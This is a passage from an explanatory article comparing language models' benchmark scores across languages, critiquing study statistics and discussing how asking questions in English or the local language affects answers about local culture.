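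This is weak evidence that being close to Spanish helps. The researchers chose Spanish as the reference point because it had the best results overall. It therefore enters the regression with a distance of zero and some of the highest scores, which alone biases the result towards showing that languages closer to Spanish do better. Choosing any top-scoring language this way would create the same bias to some extent, even if that language came first by luck.

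The regression also uses only twelve languages, and so only twelve values for distance from Spanish, to separate five effects. Italian and Catalan are the only other Romance languages in the test, so "close to Spanish" means little more than "Italian or Catalan". Catalan was significantly ahead of English only with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88% in Turkish, which is unrelated to Spanish, but 77% in Catalan, which is very similar to it.

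A model could plausibly use what it learned from Spanish text when it reads Catalan. But even if the pattern is real, it doesn't explain why a model would do better in Spanish than in English, which has far more text. A better test would leave Spanish out of the regression and predict scores in languages the researchers hadn't tried yet, such as Portuguese, Galician and Romanian.

### Script and number of speakers

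The regressions also suggest that the number of speakers matters more for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Among these, all three models did clearly better in languages with more speakers. Among languages that use the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o and Grok-3 did almost no better in the larger ones, and DeepSeek-V3 did somewhat worse.

The second group has only five languages: Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Japanese and Russian. Differences in the number of speakers account for much of the pattern, since the models scored badly in Greek, which has the fewest speakers, and better in Chinese, which has the most. Japanese is an exception, because it has about ten times as many speakers as Greek but every model scored lower in it. The script alone can't be a serious obstacle, since Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 90% in Russian.

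Moskvina and colleagues think the low scores in Greek and Japanese probably reflect the script combined with limited data. This is hard to accept for Japanese, which makes up 5.7% of a recent Common Crawl sample, compared with 4.7% for Spanish (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026, *M-GATE*). DeepSeek-V3's 73% in Chinese is also hard to explain by limited data, since its Chinese developer presumably trained it on plenty of Chinese.

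They also suggest that tokenizers handle some languages more efficiently than others. But they didn't count tokens, and as in OneRuler, tokenization should have helped English. It might explain some of the trouble with Japanese, but not why Spanish and Italian led.

### Thousands of answers to forty questions

The study treats each of a model's 40 runs as a separate participant. Forty people differ in attention, reading habits and patience, but 40 runs of GPT-4o are the same model with different random choices. If the model misunderstands one English item, it can get that item wrong 120 times, which is strong evidence that it has trouble with that item but very weak evidence about its English in general.

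GPT-4o scored 12 points higher in Spanish than in English, which is the equivalent of about five items out of 40. The paper's analysis makes this difference more than 13 times its standard error. Suppose instead that each item gives only one independent result, right or wrong. The standard error is then:

√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 40 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.071, or 7 points.

The difference is now only 1.7 times the standard error, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. This calculation is rough and probably too pessimistic, because both languages use versions of the same scenarios. But the paper's figure is far too optimistic. Its analysis accounts for some items being harder than others, but not for an item being hard in English and easy in Spanish, as a difference in wording would make it.

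The evidence for the Japanese result is much stronger. GPT-4o scored 35 points lower in Japanese than in Spanish, which is about four times the standard error by the same rough method. The other two models scored 33 and 40 points lower in Japanese.

Wording could explain some of the Spanish lead. English uses "deceived" in both halves of the example, so the reader has to notice "was" and "by". A Spanish version would probably use "engañó" in the first half and "fue engañada" in the second, whose feminine ending shows that the victim was a woman. Spanish also puts "a" before a person who is the object of a verb. If a model tends to make mistakes about who did what, these extra clues could help it even if it isn't better at Spanish in general.

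The native speakers' results count against the idea that the English items were unclear. People scored 94% in English, 95% in Spanish, and highest in Japanese. But they found nearly all the items easy in every language, so they may not have needed clues that would help a model.

All three models are also old, released between May 2024 and February 2025. The one-word limit kept them from writing out any reasoning, though an earlier study found that models did better on the English items when they gave one-word answers than when they gave longer ones. A current model that reasons before it answers would probably get most of the items right in most of the languages.

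Newer models still make related mistakes in harder text. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, and tried 133 new sentences to see what still caused errors. The models mostly preserved numbers, idioms and counterfactuals. The most reliable way to cause an error was to describe two people of the same sex and leave the reader to work out which one each pronoun meant. The models usually kept the events but mixed up who did what, whether the other language was high-resource or low-resource. So the 40 items test something difficult for models, but it is a narrow part of understanding a language.

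### Plurals of invented words

In an earlier test, GPT-3.5 did worse in English than in another language. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, gave the model invented words and asked for a different form of each, such as the past tense of "wug". Since the words don't exist, the model can't have memorised the answers. The researchers collected forms from native speakers and, in English and German, accepted any of the five most common.

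With a short prompt and no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 88.6% in German and 75.4% in English. With one example, it scored 88.9% in German and 82.8% in English. The result looks surprising because German plurals are irregular, while most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed".

The two tasks differed, however, because the English one tested the past tense of verbs and the German one tested the plural of nouns. German has eight ways to form a plural, and several could be acceptable for an invented noun, so the model had more ways to be right. In English, the model often replaced the invented word with a real one, giving "blushed" as the past tense of "blus", for example. Weissweiler and colleagues say that comparing the languages is problematic for this reason. They also found no significant link between accuracy and the number of tokens in a word.

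In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues used a more uniform version, giving models 30 invented nouns in each of four languages and asking for the plural in the same way each time. The models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan, but the difference between Spanish and English wasn't significant. Several of these researchers also worked on the comprehension test.

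People scored lowest in English of the four languages, at 84.8%, compared with 95.7% in Spanish. Some of the English nouns resembled irregular ones. "Sungus" looks like "fungus", so people and models sometimes wrote "sungi" when the researchers wanted "sunguses". The choice of nouns clearly affected the ranking. The models also did significantly worse in Catalan than in Spanish, which is the opposite of what one would expect if similarity to Spanish generally helped.

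### Newer tests of grammar and reading

Tests from the second half of 2026 mostly show English at or near the top. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests models on words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct, but "She drinks milk anymore" isn't. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so it doesn't have to follow an instruction or answer a question. The test has 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages.

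The table compares the average score of 12 multilingual models with that of a small model trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language.

| Language | Multilingual models, % | One-language model, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.5 | 92.9 | +5.6 |
| Russian | 98.7 | 97.3 | +1.4 |
| German | 98.2 | 94.9 | +3.3 |
| Spanish | 96.2 | 95.6 | +0.6 |
| Catalan | 93.9 | 97.7 | −3.8 |
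| Icelandic | 77.7 | 91.5 | −13.8 |

In raw scores, English is level with Russian and German, but this is a native test, so the English sentences may be harder. Burkert and colleagues warn against comparing languages on their own grammar test for the same reason. The one-language models' scores roughly indicate how hard each set is. Relative to those scores, the multilingual models do best in English. Güven and colleagues think this likely reflects pretraining dominated by English. In Catalan and Icelandic, the average multilingual model does worse than a small model that learned only that language. Spanish and Catalan show no sign of the Romance advantage here.

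The way researchers test a model can matter as much as the language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested subject-verb agreement in 101 languages. Comparing the probabilities that the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence identified the correct one 79% of the time. Asking the model which sentence was correct worked only 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For Gemma 4 31B, asking worked better, with 82% compared with 76%. Moskvina and colleagues only asked questions, so a model could have scored low on their test despite understanding the scenario.

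Chen and Jumelet also found that accuracy rose with the amount of web text in a language. Before post-training, the largest model in each of six families averaged 98% in the seven languages with the most text and 65% in those with the least. Post-training lowered accuracy overall, usually by more in low-resource languages. For Gemma 3 27B, it widened the gap between English and Hebrew from 7 points to about 12.

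English came out ahead in the most similar recent test of reading comprehension. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models news-style articles in 18 languages, using professional translations of English originals. The questions and answers were always in English, so only the article's language changed. On the harder questions, the models averaged 0.456 with English articles and 0.395 with Portuguese ones. Portuguese is a Romance language with plenty of text, so a general Romance advantage should have shown up here.

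The scoring probably favours English, though, because it counts the words that a model's answer shares with an English reference answer. A model that has just read the English article can reuse its wording, while one that has read the Portuguese version has to translate and may choose a different word that is just as good. This would lower the scores for every other language by a similar amount, and the results somewhat fit that pattern. The other 16 languages, many of them low-resource, averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese, much less than the 0.061 gap between Portuguese and English.

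Human judges gave some support to the finding that the language of the article matters. Comparing pairs of answers without knowing which language the model had read, they preferred the one from the higher-resource language in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference. da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive link between the size of the gap and either the script or the number of tokens. The amount of digital text was the most consistent predictor, but there were exceptions, such as Swahili, which had a smaller gap than Portuguese.

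## Questions about local culture asked in English and in the local language

Most of the tests so far cover subjects that are common in English text, such as school maths, academic subjects and made-up scenarios. People also ask models about subjects that mostly come up in another language, like Greek school holidays or Korean inheritance law. A model trained mostly on English reads questions better in English, but it may have learned about Greek school holidays from Greek web pages and recall them more easily when asked in Greek. Comparing scores in the two languages shows only which effect is larger.

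Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two. They tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, French, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Nepali, Persian, Polish and Telugu.

### Two kinds of question, each in two languages

The models answered culture-specific questions, which require local knowledge, and culture-neutral ones, which don't. Each question came in English and in the local language, which makes four conditions:

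| Kind of question | In English | In the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Culture-neutral | Original wording, from MMLU | Translation, from Global-MMLU |
| Culture-specific | Translation by Claude Sonnet 4 | Original wording, mostly from local exams |

The researchers used the same 2,058 neutral questions for every language, while the number of culture-specific questions ranged from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Native speakers selected the questions that depend on local knowledge and rated their English translations from 1 to 3, and the researchers kept only the questions whose translations got the top rating. Each culture-specific prompt also named the country, to make clear which country's law an English question about "the civil code" referred to.

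The neutral questions are there to measure how well a model handles the language in general. If its Greek is weak, it should do worse in Greek on both kinds of question. If it loses less on questions about Greece, or even does better in Greek, then something about those questions favours Greek. Zhang and colleagues define three gaps:

GlobalGap is a model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English, measured on neutral questions. LocalGap is the same difference measured on culture-specific questions. KnowledgeGap is LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

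The first two are negative when the model does better in English, unlike the English gap used for other tests, which is positive in that case. A positive KnowledgeGap means the model does better on local questions in the local language than its general skill in that language would predict.

### Putting easy and hard questions on one scale

"Ability" here comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers. Zhang and colleagues used the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model. It gives each question *i* a difficulty *bᵢ* and gives each model an ability θ for each of the four conditions. The probability of a right answer is:

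*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *bᵢ*))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A fitting program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties to make the models' actual right and wrong answers as likely as possible.

The same equation can be written with odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log(odds) = θ − *bᵢ*.

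A question is assumed to be equally difficult in both languages, so subtracting the English log-odds from the local-language log-odds cancels its difficulty, *bᵢ*, and leaves only the difference in ability.

A drop of 0.4 in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, its odds fall from 9:1 to about 6:1, or an 86% chance. If it has a 50% chance, its odds fall from 1:1 to 0.67:1, or a 40% chance. The same drop in ability therefore lowers the chance of a correct answer by 4 percentage points on the easier question and 10 on the harder one, which is why Zhang and colleagues didn't just subtract percentages.

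The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Suppose a model falls from 90% in English to 86% in Greek on neutral questions, and from 50% to 45% on questions about Greece. It loses more on the questions about Greece in percentage points (5 against 4), but half as much on the ability scale (0.2 against 0.4), so its KnowledgeGap is +0.2. Both scales agree when English leads on neutral questions and the local language leads on local ones, because the two gaps then have opposite signs on either scale.

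That is the case, on average, for the four languages with the most resources (Arabic, Chinese, French and Japanese). Their average GlobalGap is −0.54 and their average LocalGap is +0.22, so:

KnowledgeGap = 0.22 − (−0.54) = 0.76.

The published figure is 0.77, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded numbers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, switching to the local language lowers that chance to about 37% for a neutral question and raises it to about 55% for a local one.

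### English ahead on neutral questions, mixed results on local ones

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison covers general-purpose models from many developers. On neutral questions, every model did better in English than in any other language tested. The average GlobalGap was −0.79, which would mean about 64% in the other language for a model that scores 80% in English. The average gap was narrower in Chinese (−0.44) and French (−0.37).

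The table gives the averages by how much text and other data each group of languages has, with level 4 the highest.

| Level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

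Models answered local questions clearly better in the local language than in English for Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), while in most other languages they did about as well as in English or worse. Yet the KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this a masked advantage, meaning that models can access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but their weaker command of that language usually hides the benefit.

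LocalGap matters more than KnowledgeGap to someone choosing which language to type in. A person with a question about Nepal would usually have gotten slightly better answers from these models by asking in English, if the question was translated well. KnowledgeGap is more useful to developers, because it suggests that a model with better Nepali would answer more questions about Nepal correctly without learning anything new about the country.

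The French result is less certain than the Chinese one because it rests on only 139 questions. If a model gets about 60% of them right and the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two languages is roughly 0.25, so a lead of 0.42 is only 1.7 times the standard error. This calculation overstates the uncertainty because the questions are the same in both languages, but testing more models on the same 139 questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty much. The Chinese result rests on 1,000 questions, and by the same calculation its lead is about five times the standard error.

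### Where a model comes from

Models did better in the local language when their developers came from the region where it is spoken. The table compares these models with all the others on the same language.

| Models and language | LocalGap: regional / other | KnowledgeGap: regional / other |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models, Chinese | +1.07 / +0.28 | +1.44 / +0.74 |
| Two models from the United Arab Emirates, Arabic | +0.82 / −0.12 | +1.25 / +0.65 |
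| Three French models, French | +0.70 / +0.38 | +1.05 / +0.75 |
| Two pan-European models, four European languages | +0.23 / +0.05 | +0.64 / +0.64 |

The GlobalGap, the difference between the two columns, was −0.37 for the Chinese models and −0.46 for the rest, so the Chinese models weren't much better than the others at neutral questions in Chinese. Nearly all of their advantage was on questions about China. This fits what Takase and Honda found for Japan, where scores on cultural questions rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. Presumably Chinese developers collect more text about Chinese history and law, and most of it is in Chinese.

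Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They compared scores on 228 questions from a Chinese translation of MMLU with scores on 545 questions from Chinese regional exams. Three GPT models did about equally well on both. On the Chinese exams, DeepSeek's model scored 7.8 points higher and Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 12.5 points higher, but a third Chinese model, GLM-4.5, scored 4 points lower. The two sets cover different subjects, so the comparison can't show how much of these differences is due to knowledge of China.

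LocalGap also rose with the number of parameters within most model families. The four closed models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) did better on local questions in the local language than in English for most of the 13 languages. They also had some of the smallest gaps between the two languages on neutral questions, as expected from frontier models' near-equal scores across languages on translated exams, so weaker general performance in the local language hid less of its advantage on local questions.

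Developers can also make a model answer local questions better in the local language than in English by training it further on that language. Zhang and colleagues tested five such models, two for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five did better in their language than in English on local questions, with an average LocalGap of +0.41, but worse on neutral questions. Their KnowledgeGap was higher than that of general-purpose models for Greek and Polish but slightly lower for Persian and Arabic. This comparison uses the average of many general-purpose models of different sizes, not the same models before the extra training, so it is only a rough guide to the training's effect.

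### Each question does best in its original language

Translation might explain these results more simply than culture does. The models did better in English on the neutral questions, which were originally written in English, and relatively well in the local language on the local questions, which were originally written in that language. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on neutral questions and the English score on local ones. Both changes increase the KnowledgeGap.

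Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, looked for errors in machine translations of five English tests into European languages. In a French version of MMLU, for example, the answer "Wrong", a moral judgment, became "Faux", which means factually false. After allowing for whether a model got the English question right, they found that a translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. The average GlobalGap amounts to about 16 points for a model that scores 80% in English, so translation errors would account for at most about half of it, even if every question contained one.

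Lin and colleagues provide a more direct estimate of translation loss for Chinese. They had a model translate the Chinese version of the questions back into English, and GPT models scored 2.2 points lower on the result than on the original English (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). For a model that scores around 80%, that is a drop of 0.13 in ability. A loss of this size in both directions would create a KnowledgeGap of about 0.26, compared with the 0.92 that Zhang and colleagues measured for Chinese. The true loss could be larger, since Lin and colleagues discarded the questions whose back-translations differed most from the original. It could also be much larger in Telugu or Nepali. Still, translation loss seems more likely to exaggerate the KnowledgeGap than to account for all of it.

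The assumption that translation leaves each question's difficulty unchanged is wrong for individual questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested it in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), using 103 models of under 20 billion parameters and Global-MMLU, the source of the neutral questions. They first adjusted for each language's greater overall difficulty, using the questions with the most stable difficulty as a reference. On average, 31.8% of the remaining questions were still significantly harder or easier than in English, ranging from 21% in the least affected language to 69% in Swahili. The average shift was 1.5 on the ability scale, nearly twice the average GlobalGap.

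This distorts Zhang and colleagues' averages less than it might seem, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out over 2,058 questions. They cancel out less reliably over the 73 Japanese or 75 Polish questions. A shift that affects every question is harder to deal with. If translation into Telugu makes the whole exam harder, the Rasch model treats this as lower ability in Telugu, because it has no separate term for the added difficulty. Dhar and colleagues' test can't detect such a shift either, since it first removes each language's overall difficulty.

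Memorisation could have the same effect as translation loss. The English MMLU questions have been on the web for years, and many of the local exam questions are public too, but Claude's English translations of them were new. A model trained on both sets of originals would do better in English on the neutral questions and better in the local language on the local ones, regardless of its cultural knowledge. This could also help explain the Chinese models' lead, if their developers' training data contains more Chinese exam papers.

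A further control could settle much of this by using neutral questions that were first written in the local language, such as physics questions from a Korean exam. If models did relatively well in Korean on those too, the KnowledgeGap would have more to do with the original wording than with Korean culture. The regional exams contain plenty of physics and maths, so the experiment wouldn't be hard to run.

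### Guessing and written reasoning

Guessing can also produce a KnowledgeGap out of nothing. The Rasch model treats a lucky guess like any other right answer, and luck makes up a larger part of the score when questions are hard. Suppose that working in the local language costs a model 0.8 in ability on both kinds of question, and that it guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer:

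| | English | Local language | Gap on the ability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions it knows | 80.0% | 64.2% | −0.80 |
| Neutral score with guesses | 85.0% | 73.2% | −0.73 |
| Local questions it knows | 35.0% | 19.5% | −0.80 |
| Local score with guesses | 51.3% | 39.6% | −0.47 |

The measured KnowledgeGap would be −0.47 + 0.73 = 0.26, even though the language had the same effect on both kinds of question. The percentages are invented, and the error would have the opposite sign if the local questions were easier than the neutral ones. A more elaborate version of item response theory allows for guessing, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use it.

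The Rasch model also assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Dhar and colleagues found that this sharpness varies between languages even more than difficulty does. If the neutral questions are sharper, the same weakness in Greek will look larger on them. But neither sharpness nor guessing can make a model score higher in the language it is weaker in. They could therefore explain part of the KnowledgeGap in Bengali, where models score higher in English on both kinds of question, but not why models scored higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English.

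Zhang and colleagues also tested the open and closed models differently. For the open models, they used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, with no chat format and no written reasoning. The closed models wrote a reply, and the researchers took the chosen letter from it. This may explain some of the difference between open and closed models. A more important limitation is that people now mostly use models that reason before they answer.

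It isn't clear which gap reasoning would change more. Reasoning should help a model with unfamiliar wording, which would shrink the GlobalGap, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *x1* (2026), a project on models that choose which language to reason in, cites earlier work in which longer English reasoning didn't necessarily help with cultural questions, and suggests that these questions may depend more on recall.

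*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) adds that when models translate a question into English to reason about it, they sometimes make errors they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language.

### Questions without answer options

Several of these doubts don't apply to *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a test in 31 languages. For each language, native speakers wrote 500 questions about locally relevant topics from popular Wikipedia pages, such as a singer whom few people outside Sweden would know. People also translated the questions into English. The questions were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them, and the models had to produce a short answer instead of choosing one, so they could hardly guess.

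Hupkes and Bogoychev define the mother tongue effect as the local-language score minus the English score on these questions. It corresponds to LocalGap, but is measured in percentage points.

| Model | Average score, % | Mother tongue effect, points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | +3.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6 | −2.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 10.1 | −5.4 |

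The three best models did better in the local language, and Mixtral did better in English. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that stronger models are more likely to show the local advantage openly. Even for the best models, fewer than half of the questions answered correctly in at least one language were answered correctly in both. The overlap should be much higher if a model could use every fact it stored equally well from any language, although strict marking of short answers probably lowers the measured overlap somewhat.

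In *CulturALL*, models scored 36.4% on human-translated English versions of questions about local situations, about 8 points lower than on the originals. The researchers suspect that the translations lost some cultural context. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) explains a similar result differently. For every language tested, GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English, and the paper attributes English's lead in earlier research partly to general knowledge being documented more fully in English.

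Asking in the local language doesn't help if the model never learned the facts. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used open-ended questions and scored cultural knowledge separately from writing quality. For six of eight models, knowledge scores didn't change significantly between English and Igbo prompts, while language quality dropped significantly in Igbo for five. The paper concludes that the models already lack the knowledge in English. Of the other two models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, scoring clearly higher on knowledge when asked in Igbo.

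A local-language prompt can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared real surveys of how acceptable people find certain behaviour with models' estimates. In 16 societies, prompts in the local language brought the estimates modestly closer to the survey results and made them differ more from one society to another. But in a test that combined four societies with four languages, the extra differences between societies matched the real ones better for only two of the four models.

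### A Polish exam with pictures

PoVisLE, an exam about Polish culture and language from August 2026, shows how much the effect of translation can differ between models. Annotators wrote its 2,366 questions in Polish about 1,117 images (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026, *Jako Tako or Fluent?*). More than a quarter of the images came from the annotators' own collections, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Answering usually takes several steps, such as recognising a man in a photograph, working out who his wife is and recalling which sport she played.

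To test the effect of the prompt's language, the researchers had a DeepSeek model translate 465 of the questions into English and German, then corrected the translations by hand. The models got no worked examples. The table shows some of the 16 results. "Thinking" marks models that wrote out their reasoning first.

| Model | Polish, % | Change in English, points | Change in German, points |
|---|---|---|---|
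| Qwen3.5 397B, thinking | 75.2 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 61.9 | −1.3 | −6.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking | 72.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0 | −3.8 | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.9 | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | +2.1 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 49.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.8 | +8.3 | +6.1 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B (adapted to Polish) | 34.8 | −1.9 | −1.7 |

Translating the questions from Polish into English lowered the strongest Qwen3.5 model's score by 7.04 points and raised the smallest one's by 8.29. Kołos and colleagues suggest that weaker general-purpose models benefit from a language that is better represented in their training data, while stronger ones make better use of the original Polish. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern, because it was among the strongest models but did slightly better in English. The two models adapted to Polish don't fit it either,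 since they scored low but did best in Polish, probably because of their extra training in the language.

Of the 16 results, eight were higher in English and eight were lower, with an average change of −0.1 points. With 465 questions, the standard error of a difference between two languages is about 3 points, assuming independent answers. GPT-5.4's gain and most of the other small changes could therefore easily be due to chance. The changes for the largest and smallest Qwen models are more than twice the standard error, but they are the two most extreme of the 16 results, so a repeat of the test would probably find smaller changes.

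The German results show how the models do when the question is in neither Polish nor English. The small Qwen model improved almost as much in German as in English, so its gain seems to have come more from avoiding Polish than from using English. The large thinking model lost as much in German as in English, which suggests that leaving Polish hurt it, whatever the new language was.

Part of that loss may come from the wording of the questions rather than from access to knowledge. Because the researchers took 15 questions from each subcategory, about a quarter of the sample is about the Polish language, including its spelling, grammar, idioms and dialects. When a question about how Poles use a word is asked in English, it may lack a useful hint that the surrounding Polish would have given.

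The rules for answers could be a bigger problem. Models had to answer open-ended questions in Polish even when the questions were in English or German, and spelling was marked strictly. For example, the Polish name for the Warsaw Uprising is "powstanie warszawskie", and an answer with capital letters counted as wrong. After reading an English question, a model could easily capitalise the name as in English. Open-ended questions make up a third of the overall score, so a 21-point drop on them alone would produce the whole 7-point loss. Kołos and colleagues give only overall scores for the translated versions, so this can't be checked.

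Written reasoning didn't consistently help one language more than the other. It raised the largest Qwen model's score by 13 points in Polish and 8 in English, and the smallest one's by 11 and 5, but it raised Gemma's by 9 in Polish and 12 in English. Zhang and colleagues' results without reasoning therefore may not hold for models that reason.

PoVisLE has no matching set of neutral questions in both languages, so it can't be used to calculate a KnowledgeGap. As in the other tests, though, stronger models are more likely to do well in the local language. Translating a question about Poland into English may still help someone running a small model on a laptop, but a large model will usually answer as well or better if the question is left in Polish.

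### Local knowledge as a separate skill

If local knowledge depends on local text, scores on a translated English exam should predict it poorly. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 29 models and tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It compared the models' rankings on a translated MMLU with their rankings on tests written in each language, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is identical.

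The correlation was 0.89 for Swedish university entrance and professional exams, where about 14% of the questions depend on a particular culture. It was only 0.51 for a set of questions about Swedish people and events, where nearly all the questions do. After the researchers accounted for each model's size and its score on a Swedish reading test, its score on the translated exam did not significantly help predict its score on the questions about Sweden.

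The questions about Sweden were also the only ones without answer options, so the format may be partly responsible. Scores on a Danish citizenship test, which is about 95% cultural, still had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on the translated exam. Strong models tend to know more about everything, including Denmark. But a developer who wants to know whether a model can answer questions about Swedish public life should test it on such questions in Swedish, because a high score on a translated American exam may be a poor predictor of how well it will do.
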